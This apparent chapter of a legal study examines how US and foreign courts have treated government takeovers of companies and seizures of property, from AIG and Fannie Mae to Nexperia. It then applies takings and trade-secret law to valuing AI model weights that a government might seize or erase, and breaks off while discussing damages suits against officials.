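The closest American case on control of a large company arose from a loan. In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) was close to bankruptcy because it had guaranteed mortgage-related debts that were losing value fast. Over one weekend its need for cash grew from under $18 billion to more than $75 billion. On September 16 the Federal Reserve offered to lend it $85 billion, at interest, in exchange for 79.9 percent of its equity. The Treasury secretary told the chief executive that he would be replaced as a condition of the loan. The directors met the same day, and all except one thought the terms were unfavorable but better than bankruptcy.

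AIG later repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government converted its stake into ordinary shares and sold them by the end of 2012 for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

Starr International, a company controlled by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, once owned 12 percent of AIG, according to the ABA Journal's *Former AIG chief can't contest bailout terms, appeals court rules*. In 2011 it sued in the Court of Federal Claims for over $20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders, more than 274,000 of whom joined. It mainly argued that the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed charge interest on an emergency loan but not demand ownership of the borrower.

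After a 37-day trial, the US Court of Federal Claims held in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015) that the government had obtained its stake in AIG through an illegal exaction. However, Judge Thomas Wheeler awarded the shareholders nothing. He reasoned that without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and their stock would have been worth zero, so the government had left them better off.

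The award depended on what Judge Wheeler compared the shareholders' position with. Starr wanted him to compare it with the same loan without the illegal condition, which would have shown that the shareholders had lost most of their company, but he compared it with no loan at all. The government had no duty to lend, which supports his choice, but it lets an agency break the law during a rescue and keep the profit. The Brookings commentary *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* called the ruling the first decisive court rebuke of the government's response to the crisis, but expected it to have little effect.

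An AI company could face the same argument if officials took it over the week after its model caused serious harm. They would claim that lawsuits and lost customers were about to ruin it anyway.

Both sides appealed, and the shareholders lost even the finding that the government had acted illegally. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), Chief Judge Prost of the Federal Circuit held that they had no right to bring the claim. Under Delaware law, which governs AIG, a court asks who suffered the harm and who would receive the money. If AIG issued stock for too little, AIG was the one underpaid, and the shareholders' stakes shrank as a result. At the time, Delaware made an exception when a controlling shareholder enlarged its own stake at the others' expense, but Prost found that it did not apply because the government did not yet control AIG when the board accepted the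 loan. Delaware's highest court overruled the case behind that exception in 2021, so a shareholder today would have an even weaker claim.

Prost set aside the 2015 finding of illegality without deciding whether it was right. Starr asked the Supreme Court to review the Federal Circuit's ruling on standing, which the Department of Justice defended in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018). The Court declined to take the case on March 26, 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. This left no ruling in force on whether the government had been allowed to demand the stake, nearly ten years after the rescue.

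### A claim that belongs to a company that won't sue

AIG could have sued, but its board had refused. Shareholders can ask a judge for permission to sue on a company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. But under Delaware law the directors normally decide whether the company sues, so the shareholders must show that the directors wrongfully turned them down or could not judge the matter impartially. In 2013 the trial judge dismissed Starr's derivative claims, and Starr did not appeal that part of the ruling.

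By then the government had sold its last shares, so it was not directing the vote. But many of the directors had joined the board while the government was the majority owner, and the company would have looked ungrateful suing the taxpayers who had rescued it. Refusing may have been a sensible business decision for AIG in 2013, but it left a claim worth up to $20 billion with a company that didn't want to pursue it.

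The problem is worse in the control example, because the administrators hold the directors' powers and so would decide whether the company sues the secretary who chose them. A judge would almost certainly find that the administrators could not be impartial and would let the shareholders sue on the company's behalf. But any money the shareholders won would go into the company's bank account, which the administrators control, so they would benefit only if they got their company back.

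The foundation in the control example has its own claim because it lost a right that no shareholder had, the right to elect two directors. A court would probably value that right at little or nothing, for the same reasons that apply to Anthropic's Class T share.

Shareholders are better off on this point if the government seizes their shares outright, because each of them then has a personal claim for the seized shares and doesn't need the board's help to pursue it.

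### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress can also pass a law that puts a company under government management and leaves its shareholders with almost no grounds to sue. In September 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency took charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most American home loans from lenders. A law Congress had passed that July let the agency act as conservator, with all the powers of the companies' directors, officers and shareholders. The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses in exchange for stock paying a 10 percent dividend and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing.

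In August 2012 the two agencies changed the deal so that nearly all the companies' profits went to the Treasury every quarter. Profits then rose sharply. The Supreme Court noted in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the companies had paid at least $124 billion more than the 10 percent dividend would have cost. But it rejected the shareholders' main claim, because the 2008 law let the conservator act for the public's benefit and not just for the companies'.

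In 2022, the Federal Circuit also rejected the takings claims in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States*. It reasoned that the law had given the agency such broad control that shareholders no longer had a right to keep the government out of their investment. The law had also given the agency the shareholders' power to sue on the companies' behalf, so the agency that had made the deal held the right to challenge it.

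One claim succeeded, in which some of the shareholders argued that the 2012 change broke an implied promise of fair dealing in their share contracts. That claim belonged to them and not to the companies. The first jury could not agree. In August 2023 a second jury awarded the shareholders about $612 million, based on the drop in share prices on the day the change became public. The trial judge upheld the verdict in 2025, and the defendants appealed. The award was about half of 1 percent of the extra $124 billion, though the two figures measure different things.

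If Congress passed a conservatorship law for AI companies, people who bought shares afterward could hardly claim that they had expected the government to leave the companies alone. Those who already held shares would have a stronger argument, but many Fannie Mae shareholders were in that position and the Federal Circuit was not persuaded.

### Property seized from enemies

American officials gained most of their experience of taking control of companies by seizing foreign-owned ones in wartime. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let an official called the Alien Property Custodian seize German property in the United States, and Congress soon allowed him to sell it. In December 1918 he auctioned Bayer's American business, including the aspirin trademark, for $5.31 million. Bayer regained the use of its name in the United States only in 1994, when it paid $1 billion for the business that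 owned the name.

The custodian also sold several thousand German chemical patents for $271,850 to the Chemical Foundation, which the American chemical industry had set up to license them to its members. Francis Garvan, who served as custodian, was also the foundation's president. A later administration thought the price absurdly low and sued to cancel the sale. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld the sale and said that nothing in the Constitution prohibits the confiscation of enemy property. The German owners weren't parties to the case. In 1928 Congress agreed to return most of the seized property still in the government's hands, but by then American companies had been using the patents for years.

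Owners who were not enemies had a right to get their property back, though proving their claim could take decades. In 1942 the government seized nearly all the stock of General Aniline & Film, a maker of dyes and photographic film, because it believed the German chemical combine I.G. Farben secretly owned the company through a Swiss firm, Interhandel. Interhandel said it was Swiss and neutral, and sued for the shares in 1948. A judge dismissed the suit because Interhandel had not produced all the records of its Swiss bank, which Swiss law made it a crime to disclose. The Supreme Court revived the suit in 1958, in *Societe Internationale v. Rogers*.

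Interhandel and the United States settled in 1963, and in 1965 the government sold the shares for about $329 million. Interhandel received roughly $120 million and the government kept the rest. The government had voted the stock and chosen the directors for 23 years while ownership was disputed.

In *Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921), the Supreme Court held that officials may seize property they believe is the enemy's as long as the law provides for its return if they were mistaken. Sovereign funds from the Persian Gulf hold stakes in several American AI companies. In a war with an investor's country, the president could seize such a stake before any dispute over its ownership was settled. The Trading with the Enemy Act now applies only in wartime. A 2001 amendment to the main peacetime emergency statute allows confiscation, but only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in attacks on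 the United States.

### A bank valued at nothing

When Britain nationalized the mortgage lender Northern Rock in February 2008, it paid the shareholders nothing because of the rules it set for valuing their shares. The bank had suffered a run the previous September and owed the Bank of England about £25 billion. Its shares last traded at 90 pence, valuing the company at about £380 million. The statute authorizing the takeover required the independent valuer to assume that the government had withdrawn all its support, and the Treasury's order also required him to treat the bank as unable to continue in business. In December 2009 he concluded that the shares were worth nothing.

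Two hedge funds and many small shareholders challenged these assumptions because the government had not in fact withdrawn its support and the bank was still open. The English courts rejected their case, and the European Court of Human Rights dismissed it as plainly unfounded in 2012. The judges saw no reason for the public to pay investors for value that public money had created. Judge Wheeler reasoned the same way in the AIG case, but in Britain Parliament had settled the point in advance.

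Congress has less freedom to tell valuers what to ignore. It once ordered the purchase of a company's lock and dam and directed that the right to collect tolls should not count toward the price. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court held that this right had to count, because judges decide the measure of just compensation. An American statute that told valuers to ignore an AI company's federal contracts or export licenses would face the same objection. A judge might still reach a similar result without a statute, on the theory that the government needn't pay for benefits it was free to withdraw.

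### The Dutch order over Nexperia

In late September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry took partial control of Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The ministry feared that technology and production capacity would move to China, and it invoked a 1952 emergency law that let the minister block company decisions but did not transfer any shares. Within days the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put an independent administrator in charge of nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which left carmakers short of chips. The minister suspended his order in November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in place.

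Wingtech says the Dutch measures have cost it and its investors more than $8 billion, and by May 2026 it was preparing an international arbitration case against the Netherlands. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that lawyer Onno Hennis thinks the company is unlikely to get the full amount. One difficulty is that the court intervened almost immediately after the ministry, so the Dutch government can argue that the judges, not the minister, caused most of the loss.

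American officials could use that defense after a takeover that a judge had partly approved. Wingtech has another problem that a shut-out owner of an AI company would share. It lost access to Nexperia's systems outside China, its auditor refused to approve its accounts, and it needs the information in those systems to prove its losses.

Wingtech also sued in a Chinese court, under a law against foreign sanctions, for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion* reports that Wingtech is seeking the damages from the Netherlands. Zhang Jie (2026), in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, names Nexperia and other defendants accused of carrying out or assisting the Dutch measures. If Zhang's account is right, Wingtech is seeking damages from a company it still owns.

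Nexperia has now sued its owner in return. It asked a Dutch court for $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported on November 5 that the defendants include Nexperia's Chinese arm and Zhang Xuezheng, and that a Dutch court has separately granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the European Union. Because whoever runs a company decides whether it sues, AIG's directors could decline to pursue the company's claim against the government, and Nexperia's new management can pursue the company's claims against its former controller.

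Wingtech can threaten arbitration because investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a government outside its own courts. An American shareholder of an American AI company cannot do this, though some of the company's foreign investors might be able to.

### Proposals for public ownership

In 2026 several politicians and executives proposed giving the American public a share in AI companies, and their proposals did not depend on an emergency. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint directors and pay dividends to citizens. At Anthropic's first-day price, half the company would be worth about $875 billion.

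Sanders argues that the public has a fair claim to the wealth because the companies built their models from humanity's books, art, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He also thinks a few billionaires should not be the only ones who control such an important technology. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April and privately suggested a government stake to officials. Three days after Sanders's announcement, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power.

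Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that taking half of a company's stock is a taking of private property under the Constitution, just as taking half a house would be. He thinks calling it a tax changes nothing, since the government could otherwise take over a home by calling that a tax payable in land. He also notes that Sanders wants control over the companies, which an ordinary tax doesn't give. He would leave the companies' use of other people's work to lawsuits by those people, because a public fund would not compensate them.

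The raisin case supports Somin, because the Supreme Court found a taking there even though the growers kept an interest in the proceeds. The one serious legal answer from Sanders's defenders is that the Court has repeatedly distinguished taxes from takings, and Congress takes a fifth of corporate profits every year without compensating anyone. Congress could strengthen that answer by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose to pay in stock. But a tax on merely owning shares might then break the rule that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether that rule covers a tax on wealth.

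The form of the levy would also affect who could challenge it. If the companies had to issue new shares to the fund, their existing shareholders would be diluted, as AIG's were. Under the 2017 ruling, the claim would belong to the companies, whose boards would then include the fund's directors.

Somin finds constitutional objections harder to make when the government obtains shares through pressure and subsidies, as it did with Intel. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, counts about 20 private companies in which the Trump administration holds a stake. A company that hands over stock to keep its licenses or contracts can argue that the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. Starr made that argument about AIG, and the trial judge dismissed it before trial. The Federal Circuit never ruled on it, because it decided that the shareholders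 lacked standing to bring the claim.

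## Setting a price on model weights

Shareholders who lose control of a company can cite its share price, but a company that loses a model has no quoted price for it. The company must first show that the weights were property under the Fifth Amendment, which nobody disputed about the steamboats in United States v. Russell.

### Whether weights are property

The Constitution doesn't define property, so judges look to another source, usually state law, to determine what rights an owner had before the government acted. For model weights, that source is almost certainly trade secret law, because copyright may not cover them. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that patents also offer little protection, because a patent requires an invention specific enough to define in an application, while most progress in AI comes from better data, more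 computing and accumulated know-how.

Trade secret law covers weights more readily. The definition the Supreme Court used in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) includes any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. Weights easily fit this definition. Sprankling asks in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* whether AI-generated information should qualify, and who would own it if so. These questions are harder for a molecule that a model proposes than for the model's weights, since the lab chose the data and designed and paid for the training.

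Trade secret rights in model weights last only while the weights stay secret, so a developer that publishes them for anyone to download has none. A developer that keeps its weights private still has to show that it took real care to protect them. After a seizure, the government's lawyers would ask how many employees could copy the file and whether intruders already had, and a company with weak security could lose its compensation.

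### Pesticide data

To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it had spent more than $23.6 million on that data. Congress let the agency rely on one company's data when a competitor applied to sell a similar product, and disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that this took its property.

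The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the data was property, to the extent that Missouri law treated it as a trade secret. Whether the agency's use was a taking depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 22, 1972, the statute did not guarantee secrecy. From then until September 30, 1978, it barred the agency from disclosing data that qualified as a trade secret, or using it for a competitor without consent. After that, companies knew in advance from the statute how the agency could use and disclose what they submitted. Only data from the middle period could support a claim, because Monsanto had good reason to expect secrecy only then.

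A lab that lends its model to government testers under a written promise of confidentiality would be in the same position as Monsanto in the middle period, and would have a good claim if the agency passed the weights to a contractor. A lab that submitted weights under a licensing law that allowed the agency to share them would have a poor claim. The company in the erasure example is better off than either lab because it submitted nothing and accepted no conditions.

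A government's promise of secrecy can also limit what it can do later. Some proposed AI safety laws let developers redact trade secrets from the safety plans they publish. According to a commentary in Lawfare, such exemptions could weaken a state's power to demand fuller disclosure in the future.

After the agency used Monsanto's data, Monsanto could still use it to develop new products and get permission to sell abroad. The Court called this irrelevant. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so letting them use it destroys that value even if the owner keeps the data. A lab whose weights an agency had copied would quote this passage first. The passage helps the lab less if the agency runs the copy on its own computers without sharing it, because the lab then keeps most of its lead over competitors.

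Congress had also required a competitor who relied on Monsanto's data within fifteen years of its submission to offer Monsanto compensation. If the two could not agree, either could demand binding arbitration, and courts could review the result only for fraud or misrepresentation. The Court held that Monsanto had to use this procedure first and could then sue the government under the Tucker Act if the payment fell short of just compensation. The next year, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), it rejected an argument that the arbitrators were unlawfully doing the work of judges.

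Musser wants AI regulators to copy the arbitration scheme. He thinks judges would then be less likely to strike down a whole statute or second-guess the arbitrator's figure. The scheme suits disclosure rules, where a competitor gains something and can pay for it, better than erasure orders, where no competitor receives the model and the Treasury would have to pay. Congress could still appoint arbitrators for erasure orders, and agreeing on their valuation method would be much easier before an emergency than after one.

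### Cigarette recipes and training data

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report every added ingredient in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions of dollars on their formulas, and several had tried and failed to copy competitors' recipes by chemical analysis. The state didn't dispute that publication would probably reveal the recipes.

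The tobacco companies won by two votes to one in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002). Judge Torruella distinguished *Monsanto* because the companies had not volunteered anything. Massachusetts also argued that its own law allowed it to require the disclosure of trade secrets, so the companies never had a right to keep them secret. Torruella answered that a state can't protect trade secrets in general and then pass a statute removing that protection from one industry. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court also found that the state had offered no substantial benefit in return, since the companies were already selling a legal product.

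The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys its whole value and is therefore an automatic taking. Torruella was uncomfortable extending that rule from land to other property, so he applied the three *Penn Central* factors and still found a taking. Erasing a model is about as complete a loss as possible, so the first approach would strongly favor its owner. Under the second, the judge would also weigh the reason for the order, including the government's evidence of danger. Musser notes that this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets, so there is little other guidance.

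Elon Musk's company xAI tried to use the same theory against California. A state law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether the developer bought or licensed it. On December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, compel it to speak and leave it guessing about what to disclose. It published a short summary the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published summaries, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

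On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too abstract because it argued that differences between datasets give developers an edge without alleging how its own data was unusual. xAI appealed, and at the argument on November 18 the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of its case, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and the law is still in force.

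A company that had lost its weights would have less trouble with the requirement that defeated xAI, because weights are one identifiable file that no other developer has. Training methods are harder to claim. A company that says the government took its know-how would have to identify each method and show that competitors don't use it, all in a suit against the government that took it.

### Why patents are different

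Some AI companies also hold patents. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, when the government or its contractor uses a patented invention without a license, the owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but can't get an order to stop the use. The usual award is a royalty, roughly what a license would have cost.

Because Congress provided this suit, courts have seldom had to decide whether the Fifth Amendment protects patents too. The question arose in *Zoltek Corp. v. United States*, which involved a patented way of making carbon-fiber sheets for military aircraft. Some of the manufacturing took place in Japan, and section 1498 excludes claims that arise abroad, so Zoltek argued that the government had taken its patent. In 2006 the Federal Circuit held that Zoltek could not bring that claim.

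Musser cites the Federal Circuit's *Zoltek* ruling and a 2018 Supreme Court decision, *Oil States v. Greene's Energy*, which describes patents as "public franchises", as signs that the Takings Clause may not cover patents. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the Federal Circuit vacated *Zoltek* in 2012 when it found another way to let the company sue, and the Supreme Court said in *Oil States* that it was not denying that patents are property under the Takings Clause. Still, a patent owner has a dependable way to get a royalty, while a trade secret owner has a constitutional claim that no court has yet applied to an AI model.

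### How courts set the price

If a judge finds that the weights were property and that the government took them, the company gets their fair market value on the day of the taking. Courts developed the rules for calculating that value in cases about land, ships and commodities, and most refinements to those rules favor the government.

*United States v. Miller* (1943) arose from the building of Shasta Dam in northern California. The new lake would flood a stretch of railroad, so the government condemned land for another line. By then people had built a settlement on former brushland, and prices had risen. The Supreme Court held that owners could not collect the part of the rise that came from the project if their land had probably been within its scope from the time the government committed to it, because the public would then be paying for value that its own plans had created.

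The Court applied similar reasoning to a wartime market in *United States v. Cors* (1949). The government requisitioned a steam tug in 1942 and offered $9,000. The Court of Claims awarded $15,500, the going price in New York harbor, but the military's need for tugs had pushed that price up. The Supreme Court reversed the award, reasoning that the owner should not profit from a shortage that the government's emergency demand had caused.

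Courts have awarded owners the full market price when buyers other than the government had driven it up. When the government requisitioned coal for the Navy under a First World War statute, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. New River Collieries* (1923) that the owner was due the high price exporters were paying at the time. An AI company would therefore want evidence that banks and foreign firms were bidding for its model, and the government would want evidence that the bids came from the Pentagon.

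Legal price limits can reduce compensation further. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a trading company. The wartime ceiling price was 6.63 cents a pound, the company wanted 22 cents, and the Court of Claims awarded 15 cents. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) the Supreme Court held that the ceiling price was just compensation, which cut the award from about $114,000 to about $50,000. The company had pointed out that no law forced it to sell at the ceiling price and that it could have stored the pepper until controls ended, but the Court thought it would be unfair to reward people for holding back scarce goods in wartime.

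No law currently caps the price of AI models. If Congress capped it in an emergency, the cap would probably also limit what the government had to pay for a model it later seized.

Courts base compensation on the owner's loss and ignore the taker's gain. The majority in the laundry case took this principle from a 1910 opinion by Justice Holmes. Courts also exclude most of the further losses that a taking causes. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government had taken land in Maryland for a weapons testing ground from a family that grew and canned a special grade of corn on it. The family could not find suitable land elsewhere and lost the business. The Supreme Court held that the government owed them for the land but not for the business, because it had meant to take only the land.

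The rule on interest is the only one that clearly helps owners. In most suits the United States pays no interest unless a statute or contract provides for it. But in *Seaboard Air Line Railway v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires full compensation as of the day of the taking, so an owner paid late must receive an additional amount for the delay. Judges have used different rates, including the yield on one-year Treasury securities and an index of top-rated corporate bonds. An owner who wins on illegal exaction usually gets no interest, which is a reason to prefer a takings claim where both are available.

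### Why these rules fit weights badly

Nobody sells frontier weights on an open market, so there are hardly any comparable sales. The nearest examples are deals like Microsoft's with the start-up Inflection in 2024. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, and hired most of its staff. It's hard to tell how much of that price was for the models and how much for the people.

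Without comparable sales, experts would estimate what the model would have earned and convert that to a present value, or add up what it would cost to rebuild. Both methods are legitimate, but they can give very different answers, and the company's expert will choose the method that gives the higher value.

Pricing the weights is even harder if the law forbids selling them. A government that feared a model might have banned its transfer, and its lawyers could then argue that an asset with no lawful buyer has no market value. The company could respond by citing the Internal Revenue Service, which once valued a Robert Rauschenberg work at $65 million for estate tax even though selling it was a crime because it included a stuffed bald eagle. The heirs had valued it at zero, and they settled in 2012 by giving it to a museum. A tax dispute doesn't bind a court in a takings case, but the government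 would look inconsistent if it argued that the weights were worth nothing because they couldn't be sold.

A model can lose much of its value within months, when competitors release better ones. A buyer would know this and pay less, so the price on the day of the taking already includes the expected decline. If the government erases a model in March and a competitor releases a better one in April, the April release should therefore not reduce the company's compensation unless buyers in March expected it.

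The valuation date can matter more than the valuation method. For example, officials might order a company to seal a $100 billion model while they investigate, then erase it six months later, when it is worth half as much. If the taking happened on the day of the erasure, the price is $50 billion. The company would argue that the sealing began a single taking and that the price is $100 billion. The government would describe the six months as temporary regulation, for which it owes nothing unless the company wins under the *Penn Central* test. If the government's argument succeeds, an agency could greatly reduce what it owes by sealing a model and delaying its erasure.

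When an agency copies weights and shares them with no one, the award would be roughly the one in the earlier example of an eighteen-month license. If the copy reaches a competitor, *Monsanto* points to a different measure, the drop in the market value of the secret. In the control example, the administrators gave the weights to a defense contractor. Suppose buyers would have paid $100 billion for the model when only its owner had it, and $65 billion once the contractor had it too. The loss is $35 billion, even though the owner's file is unchanged. The figure would depend on what the contractor could lawfully do with its copy, so a promise to use the weights only for military work would reduce the award.

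Officials usually discuss an emergency order before they sign it, which can lower a model's price. Suppose the president says in January that the government may have to shut down the most capable models, and the price of one falls from $100 billion to $60 billion before he orders its erasure in March. The company has a good precedent for claiming the higher price in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), where the Supreme Court held that a court must ignore any drop in value caused by the expected taking, just as it must ignore a rise under *Miller*.

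The precedent covers only the effect of the taking. If the price fell because Congress was considering licenses for all large models, the company would have to accept the lower price, since every developer faces that risk. The president's remarks in January could plausibly count as part of the taking or as part of that general risk, and a judge would have to decide how much of the $40 billion drop came from each. Parliament could tell Northern Rock's valuer what to assume about government support, but Congress has little room to settle such questions that way under *Monongahela*.

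### A model worth $100 billion

Suppose a company worth $500 billion loses its newest model to an erasure order. The model cost $5 billion to train, and a buyer would have valued it at $100 billion. The company can train a replacement in a year, during which the lost model would have earned $40 billion in profit. Assume that the order was a taking and that no necessity defense applies.

| Measure | Payment | Likely result |
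|---|---|---|
| Cost of training the model again | $5 billion | The government's preferred figure |
| Price a buyer would have paid for the weights | $100 billion | The usual rule |
| Price of the weights plus the lost year's profit | $140 billion | Unlikely |
| Value of the whole company | $500 billion | Only if the government took the company |

The company's loss is less than the full $500 billion, because it still has its staff, data centers, older models and name. The loss would be closer to that figure if the order had also destroyed the training data and the saved intermediate versions of the model, since the company might then have no business left to rebuild.

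The main dispute would be over whether the weights are worth $5 billion or $100 billion. Government economists would ask why anyone would pay $100 billion for something that takes $5 billion to make. The company would answer that only it can make the model for $5 billion, because that figure leaves out the years of failed experiments and the methods it learned from them. A buyer would also be paying to have the model a year sooner. *Monsanto* supports the company here. The Court spoke of the loss in the data's market value, and did not suggest that Monsanto should get back the $23.6 million it had spent. In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), a church wanted the cost of replacing its summer camps, about $5.8 million, and the Court limited it to their much lower market value. By the same reasoning, the government shouldn't be able to insist on replacement cost when it is lower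 than market value.

The $100 billion figure is unreliable too. It is what one buyer would have been willing to pay, and if no one else would have offered nearly as much, the buyer and the company might have agreed on less. An appraiser would also have to assume that the company sold the weights outright and stopped using them, which no leading developer has ever done with its best model.

The company probably cannot recover the $40 billion. It is profit that the business would have made with the model, and the Maryland canners could not recover theirs under the same rule. The company could cite the Omaha laundry, which won the right to claim compensation for its customer base after a temporary occupation shut it down, since a year without a model is temporary in much the same way. But the laundry could claim only what a buyer would have paid for its trade, not the profits it missed. The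 army had also occupied the laundry's plant, while the AI company still has its offices and servers.

Adding the $40 billion to the price would also count some income twice, because a buyer who pays $100 billion is paying for what the model will earn, including in its first year. The price leaves out profit that depends on the company's own sales staff and customers, so the company gets no compensation for losing customers who sign long contracts with a competitor during the year.

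If the replacement is as good as the original and the customers come back, the company has lost $45 billion, made up of $5 billion for training and $40 billion in profit. It would then receive more than twice its loss under the usual rule and a ninth of it under the government's measure. The government can't easily argue for $45 billion, because it would have to admit that the lost profit counts. If the customers don't come back, the loss could be more than $100 billion.

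Russell and the Pewee Coal Company each waited eight years for a final ruling. Over eight years, interest compounded annually would add about $37 billion to a $100 billion award at 4 percent and about $53 billion at 5.5 percent. The choice between a Treasury rate and a corporate bond rate could therefore be worth more than the model cost to train. Interest compensates for the delay in receiving the price, but it doesn't cover the cost of borrowing money to survive the year without a model, which might be what ruins the company.

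Anthropic is the largest real developer whose shares the public can trade. At its closing price on November 19, its first day of trading, it was worth 3.5 times as much as the invented company in the example. If one model also accounted for a fifth of Anthropic's value, that model would be worth about $350 billion, or $280 billion at the $1.4 trillion target that Porcaro cited nine days earlier. Nobody outside the company knows whether a fifth is the right share, and Anthropic sells several models.

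Public trading in a developer's shares gives a court evidence it lacked when every leading developer was privately held. Lawyers could measure how far the shares fell on the day of an erasure order, as the Fannie Mae jury did with the 2012 change in the dividend terms. The government would object that most of the fall came from lost customers, departing researchers and fear of the next order, and that it does not have to pay for any of these. The company would then need an expert to estimate how much of the fall came from losing the model itself.

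## Damages suits against the officials themselves

An owner who can't get money from the United States can try suing the official who gave the order. For more than a century after independence, this was the ordinary remedy for an illegal seizure, because Congress had consented to few suits against the government. Judge Dyk relied on that history in his *Darby* dissent. Congress and the Supreme Court have now barred most such suits.

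### When officers paid and Congress repaid them

In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's administration instructed captains to seize those sailing from French ports as well. That December, Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish* on its way from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St. Thomas. The ship turned out to be Danish. The trial judge returned the ship and its cargo but refused damages, because Little had good reason to suspect that it was American.

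An appeals court awarded the owners about $8,500, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Chief Justice Marshall admitted that he had first thought the president's instructions might excuse Captain Little, but he concluded that they could not "legalize an act which without those instructions would have been a plain trespass." Congress passed an act in 1807 to cover what Little owed.

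Good faith did not help officers much. In *Bates v. Clark* (1877), the Supreme Court held an army officer liable for seizing liquor that he wrongly believed was in Indian country, where the law banned it. In *Maley v. Shattuck* (1806), the Court made a naval commander pay the value of a ship he had seized without probable cause, even though a stronger force had since taken it from him. By that rule, an official who illegally copied a model's weights and then lost them to thieves would also owe the owner for the theft.

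The best-known of these cases came from the Mexican War. Manuel Harmony, a New York merchant, followed the American army into Mexico with a wagon train of goods, in trade the government had approved. When he wanted to stop, Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell, on his commander's orders, made him continue with the troops. The army used his wagons and mules in the battle of Sacramento, where he lost most of the animals. He could not move his goods when the army left Chihuahua, and the Mexican authorities confiscated them.

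Harmony sued Mitchell in New York, and a jury awarded him roughly $90,000. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Mitchell v. Harmony*. Chief Justice Taney accepted that an officer may take private property when the danger is immediate and the need too urgent to wait, and that the government must then pay. But the danger to Harmony's goods had been remote, and a superior's order did not excuse an illegal act. Congress later paid the judgment for Mitchell.

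Under this system, a court decided whether the seizure was legal, and Congress decided separately whether the officer deserved to be repaid. The owner did not need the government's consent to sue. Pfander and Hunt (2010) found in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* that Congress granted most officers' requests in the decades before the Civil War. But Congress could refuse to pass a private act repaying the officer, and the owner could then collect only what the officer had.

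### Bivens and its two extensions

Those early suits rested on ordinary tort law, such as trespass. In 1871 Congress passed a statute, now known as section 1983, that lets people sue state and local officials for violating the Constitution. Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officials, as Justia Verdict's *The Illinois Bivens Act* (2025) points out.

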